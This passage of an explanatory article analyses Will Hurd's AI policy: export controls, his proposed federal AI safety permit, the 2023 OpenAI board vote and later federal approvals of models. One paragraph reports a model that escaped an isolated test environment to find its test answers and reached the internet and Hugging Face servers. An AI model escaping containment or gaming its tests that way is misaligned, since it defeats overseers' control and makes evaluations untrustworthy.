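Hurd co-chaired a hearing on the rule in January 2016. In the transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), he argued that cyber weapons differ from conventional weapons because the same code can be used to steal or protect. He called the rule so "broad and vague" that it would do profound damage to the country's cybersecurity, and said defenders could not delay an urgent fix while officials processed paperwork. He also asked whether export control was the right way to keep dangerous digital tools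 from despots. Within weeks, the administration decided to renegotiate the controls, which Langevin (2016) welcomed in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*.

The two positions are compatible if Hurd's 2023 proposal is about chips, since stopping an attack doesn't require sending chips overseas within the hour. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export rules, said at the 2016 hearing that all such controls cost companies money, but that the one on intrusion software would also have hurt the country's ability to defend itself. The harm from chip controls is mostly financial.

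Hurd's later statements support this reading. In a public debate at Johns Hopkins University in May 2025, he argued for restricting chip exports to China. Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* quotes him saying that America might not get AGI right, but that he knew "for a fact the Chinese government won't". He again brought up nuclear fission and the advantage of moving first. *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that he also complained that Chinese companies operated freely in the United States while China shut American ones out, and said that with some reciprocity there would be no debate about chip controls. This fair-trade argument is hard to reconcile with his argument about AGI, because if coming second would be a disaster, China could not make chip sales safe by opening its market.

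His opponents doubted that the controls worked. Paul Triolo, a technology strategist, said most experts put Chinese companies only three months behind in developing advanced models, and that the controls had pushed them to cooperate and innovate. Lindsay Gorman, on Hurd's side, replied that the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had complained that his company's real problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Both can be true, since a company can be short of chips and still find ways to keep up.

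But Hurd's 2023 wording covered more than chips. "Sensitive AI technology" could include software, research and trained models, and his own objections from 2016 apply fully to those. A model that can find software flaws is as useful to people who fix them as to people who exploit them, and a vague rule could stop American researchers from sharing it with allies. The 2020 resolution was better than the plan on this point because it at least named particular hardware.

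### Reception

Hurd was the first Republican candidate to publish an AI plan, and the Washington Examiner thought he was the first in either party. Axios reported that his rivals, including Vivek Ramaswamy and Doug Burgum, who both came from the technology industry, had avoided specifics on AI. A week earlier, however, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to a forum on AI. Schumer hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year, starting with AI-generated election misinformation, which Hurd's plan addresses only in its line on deepfakes.

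The coverage was friendly and brief. Axios, the Washington Examiner and Nextgov quoted the line about permits, but none noted that Hurd had not said who would issue them.

Hurd's campaign drew little support. In July he had 1 percent in a New Hampshire poll, against 37 percent for Donald Trump, and 0 percent in a national poll. He was still no higher than 1 percent nationally when the plan came out. He did not qualify for either of the first two debates, so he never had to defend the permit in front of his rivals. He withdrew on 9 October 2023, 19 days after publishing the plan.

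## After Altman's firing: Hurd on OpenAI's governance and the safety permit

On 17 November 2023, five and a half weeks after Hurd ended his campaign, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. The directors said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they had lost confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day.

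By Saturday evening, OpenAI's executives were negotiating for Altman's return and the board's resignation, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023). That weekend, the directors also had a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were interested in merging the two companies and running the combined company. Ilya Sutskever, who opposed the merger, described the call in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The merger talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

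Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. On 21 November, the directors agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI announced a new board of Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only director behind the firing who kept his seat.

The following March, the law firm WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had neither made a full inquiry nor let him answer their concerns (OpenAI).

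### The vote without Hurd

Six directors were left by November: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so all four of his opponents had to agree.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes the bylaws that the charity adopted in January 2016. Under those bylaws, a meeting counted only if more than half of the directors in office attended, and a majority of those present could make a decision. The bylaws also limited the board to seven seats. Nine people sat on it in 2021, so OpenAI had presumably amended that limit and may have changed other rules.

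If the voting rule had stayed the same, Hurd's vote alone could not have saved Altman. The table shows the result if the same four directors vote for dismissal and everyone else votes against.

| Departed directors who stay | Size of board | Votes needed | Result of four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Altman is out |
| Hurd | 7 | 4 | Altman is out |
| Hurd and either Reid Hoffman or Shivon Zilis | 8 | 5 | Altman stays |
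| Hurd, Hoffman and Zilis | 9 | 5 | Altman stays |

Any two of the three departed directors could therefore have blocked the firing if they had both opposed it.

The 2016 bylaws also let the four directors act without warning Altman. Board meetings required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and acting without a meeting required every director's consent. But the directors were also the charity's legal "members", and a majority of members could remove a director in writing, without notice. The four could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board this way and then, as the only remaining directors, dismissed Altman as chief executive. It is unclear whether they acted in this order, but secrecy mattered to them. Sutskever testified that he didn't show Altman his 52-page memo on Altman's conduct because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

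Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he was waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several members left in quick succession. He did not remember who had left. Even if Hurd had stayed, four votes would have been a majority of the seven-member board.

Hurd might have changed the discussions before the vote. Sutskever dealt only with the independent directors, and Hurd had been one of them. If Hurd had stayed on the board, the others would have had to bring him in or hide the plan from him. He could have asked for the fuller inquiry that WilmerHale later found the board had not done, or become a fifth vote against Altman.

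The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the three departures had tipped the board towards academics and outsiders who were less loyal to Altman. This fits Sutskever's testimony, but it doesn't show that all three would have protected Altman. According to Semafor, Hoffman left at Altman's insistence and was privately unhappy about it, though he might have had the stature to stop the firing. Zilis worked for Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, and she later testified that the board was angry about the release of ChatGPT. Hurd's worries about AGI were close to those of Altman's critics, but the directors said they fired Altman over concerns about his candor, and Hurd has not said what he thought of that.

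### The Politico essay

Hurd published his Politico essay at the end of January 2024, before WilmerHale had finished its review. He wrote that he did not know why the board had fired Altman. He questioned whether four people should have the power to make such a decision and whether OpenAI's structure was too complicated. He concluded that the government had to set rules, writing that AI's governance could not be left to "the whims of a few people", a line quoted in The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board*. He made the same case on the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI*, where he and the host, Steven Overly, discussed what could be done. According to the episode summary, he warned that AI is too powerful to leave to a few Silicon Valley players.

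The criticism is a little awkward coming from Hurd, who had been one of those few people for two years. The power he questioned was also the main safeguard in OpenAI's design, since a board that cannot dismiss the chief executive has little control over him.

Public rules and a better board also address different problems. A law can bind every AI company, including those whose directors care only about profit, but it can't make a chief executive honest with his board. More directors or a proper inquiry might have led to a better decision about Altman without affecting OpenAI's competitors. Hurd responded to a governance failure at one company by proposing to regulate all of them, and he said little about how to repair OpenAI itself.

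The permit could still have helped OpenAI's directors check Altman's disputed account of GPT-4's safety approvals. If a federal agency had been responsible for approving the model, the directors could have asked the agency.

Hurd made two other recommendations, both from his campaign. According to The Hill, he wanted developers to pay creators whose work they use to train AI, which is the broader reading of the campaign plan's ambiguous wording. He also wanted existing laws to apply to AI, so that a developer could be liable for harm its product causes.

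Permits are meant to prevent harm, while liability applies after it occurs. A court can compensate someone whom an AI system wrongly denied a loan, and the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful. But Hurd feared consequences as irreversible as those of nuclear war, which damages could not remedy. If he was right about the danger, the permit is the more important proposal.

The essay's $10.5 trillion figure for the cost of cybercrime is worldwide, not American. It matches a 2020 forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures for global losses in 2025. The US economy produced about $28 trillion in 2023, so American losses on that scale would not be credible.

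### How the safety permit would work

The essay filled some of the gaps in the campaign plan. The White House would first define "powerful AI" by how autonomously a system acts and how much is at stake in its decisions. A developer whose model met the definition would apply to NIST for a permit and could release the model only after NIST approved it. Hurd said this would ensure that powerful systems met "safe, reliable and agreed upon standards".

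President Biden had taken a different approach in an executive order three months earlier. His order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer had to tell the government about the training and share the results of its safety tests, including whether users could trick the model into bypassing its guardrails, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The developer could then release the model without waiting for the government to respond.

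Biden's threshold was much easier to apply. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they know before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of the threshold, so Biden's order would not have covered the model that frightened Hurd. Hurd's own definition might have covered it if officials had judged GPT-4 autonomous enough, but nobody could have been sure beforehand.

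The two approaches would work better together. A computing threshold could determine which developers have to submit a model for testing, and the test results could then determine whether the model needs a permit.

### Problems with the permit

NIST makes voluntary technical standards and does not license products. *America is sleepwalking into a permanent DEI bureaucracy that regulates AI*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper hostile to federal AI rules, accurately describes the agency's usual work as setting standards "for everything from steel to quantum-proof encryption". To block a release, NIST would need new legal powers, inspectors, penalties and an appeals process. Companies might also become less open with an agency that could punish them.

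Congress could get around this by having NIST write the tests and another agency issue the permits. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which already has an office that licenses exports. NIST has also gained some of the necessary expertise. After Biden's order, it set up an AI Safety Institute to test models by agreement with their developers. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

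Hurd's definition of powerful AI is a harder problem, because autonomy depends partly on how people use a model. A language model that only answers questions has little autonomy, but it has much more if a customer connects it to email, a bank account and a program that lets it run for hours. The stakes also vary, since one customer may use it to write birthday cards and another to manage a power grid. NIST would have to judge the model before knowing how customers would use it.

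Testing for specific dangerous abilities would be more workable. Altman suggested this to a Senate committee in May 2023, giving as an example a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto other computers. Testers can also measure the length of the tasks a model can finish without help. These tests would give officials something to measure, but they don't establish how much autonomy is too much.

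A permit for release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes a model that broke out of an isolated test environment to find the answers to its test. It got onto the internet and into the servers of Hugging Face, a large platform for AI developers. A developer following Hurd's rule could have had the same accident, because it would not yet have needed a permit.

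Congress could require approval earlier, before a company trains a very large model or gives it access to outside systems. That would be more intrusive, and officials would have to judge a model before they could test it properly. A lighter option is the AI Incident Reporting Act, one of the 2026 bills covered in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. Developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. A reporting duty cannot prevent the first accident, but it would cover models the public has never used.

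Finally, licensing may protect the companies that already lead the field. In that May 2023 testimony, Altman himself asked for a new agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety rules. OpenAI can afford lawyers and months of testing more easily than a startup can, so a permit requirement could keep out competitors even if every official acted fairly. Reason's *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* makes the libertarian case against treating AI models like new drugs, an approach close to Hurd's proposal.

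The cost to startups depends mainly on which systems the government requires to have a permit. If only the few most capable systems needed one, a startup adapting a small model would pay nothing, and the companies that can train those systems already spend huge sums. Hurd's definition is risky for startups because a cheap model can make high-stakes decisions and so might need a permit too.

Altman's interest in licensing is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but not enough to reject it, since a rule that helps a company can also help the public. Hurd's financial interest was probably small. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity, though he had left the board by then.

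### Federal power over model releases since 2023

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Republicans had questioned its legality from the start, because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing critical goods in wartime or an emergency. At a 2024 U.S. House hearing, a speaker from South Carolina called this "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal" and said the attorneys general of 20 states agreed. If a president's power to demand test results was in doubt, a permit that could stop a release would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

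The Trump administration nevertheless restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June 2026. A letter from the Commerce Department required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded that night by shutting off both models for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

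Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Lutnick then lifted the controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

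The episode resembles Hurd's permit in that a company had to satisfy the Commerce Department before people could use its model. But the government had not published a test for Anthropic to pass, and had not made the order public when lawyers first analyzed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law governs transfers of sensitive technology, but Lutnick extended it to cover the use of a model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

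By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both obtained government approval before widely releasing their latest models. Axios reported that this would have been unthinkable months earlier, and that the companies had to negotiate with several agencies that were sometimes at odds. Other developers could expect the same as officials carried out a cybersecurity executive order that set standards and procedures.

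These events make Hurd's idea look more realistic than it did in 2023, when it was unusual for a Republican to call for government approval of AI models. They also strengthen the case for requiring that approval by law. A law could name one agency, make the tests public and set a deadline for a decision. Anthropic had none of these when it shut off its models. Hurd's essay specified the agency but not the tests or the deadline.

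### OpenAI's restructuring and Hurd's later work

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the structure that Hurd had questioned. The capped-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The charity holds special shares that let its board appoint and remove the company's directors.

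The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This rule is narrower than the one in Hurd's time, when the mission came ahead of profit in every decision. It also leaves room for argument about which decisions concern safety, since a product launch, for example, can be both a commercial and a safety matter. The structure is hardly simpler than the one Hurd found complicated, because a charity still controls a company, now with two sets of legal duties.

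Dismissing the chief executive now also requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The newsletter summarizes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. On a board of Altman and eight outsiders, dismissing him would take six votes instead of five.

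But the new rule would not have prevented Altman's firing in 2023. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were the only directors who did not work for OpenAI, and all three wanted him removed. Even if Hurd had still been on the board and opposed the firing, they would have made up more than two-thirds of the four outside directors. The charity's board can still replace the company's directors if they refuse to act. When OpenAI restructured, Altman and D'Angelo were the only directors left from Hurd's time.

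Hurd joined CHAOS Industries, a defense technology company, in October 2024. He has also had a role at Personal AI, a startup that builds AI models from a user's own data. His main public argument about AI in 2025 was for chip controls against China, which he made in the Johns Hopkins debate that May. His job at CHAOS gave him a financial interest in military competition with China, but he had held the same views in Congress.
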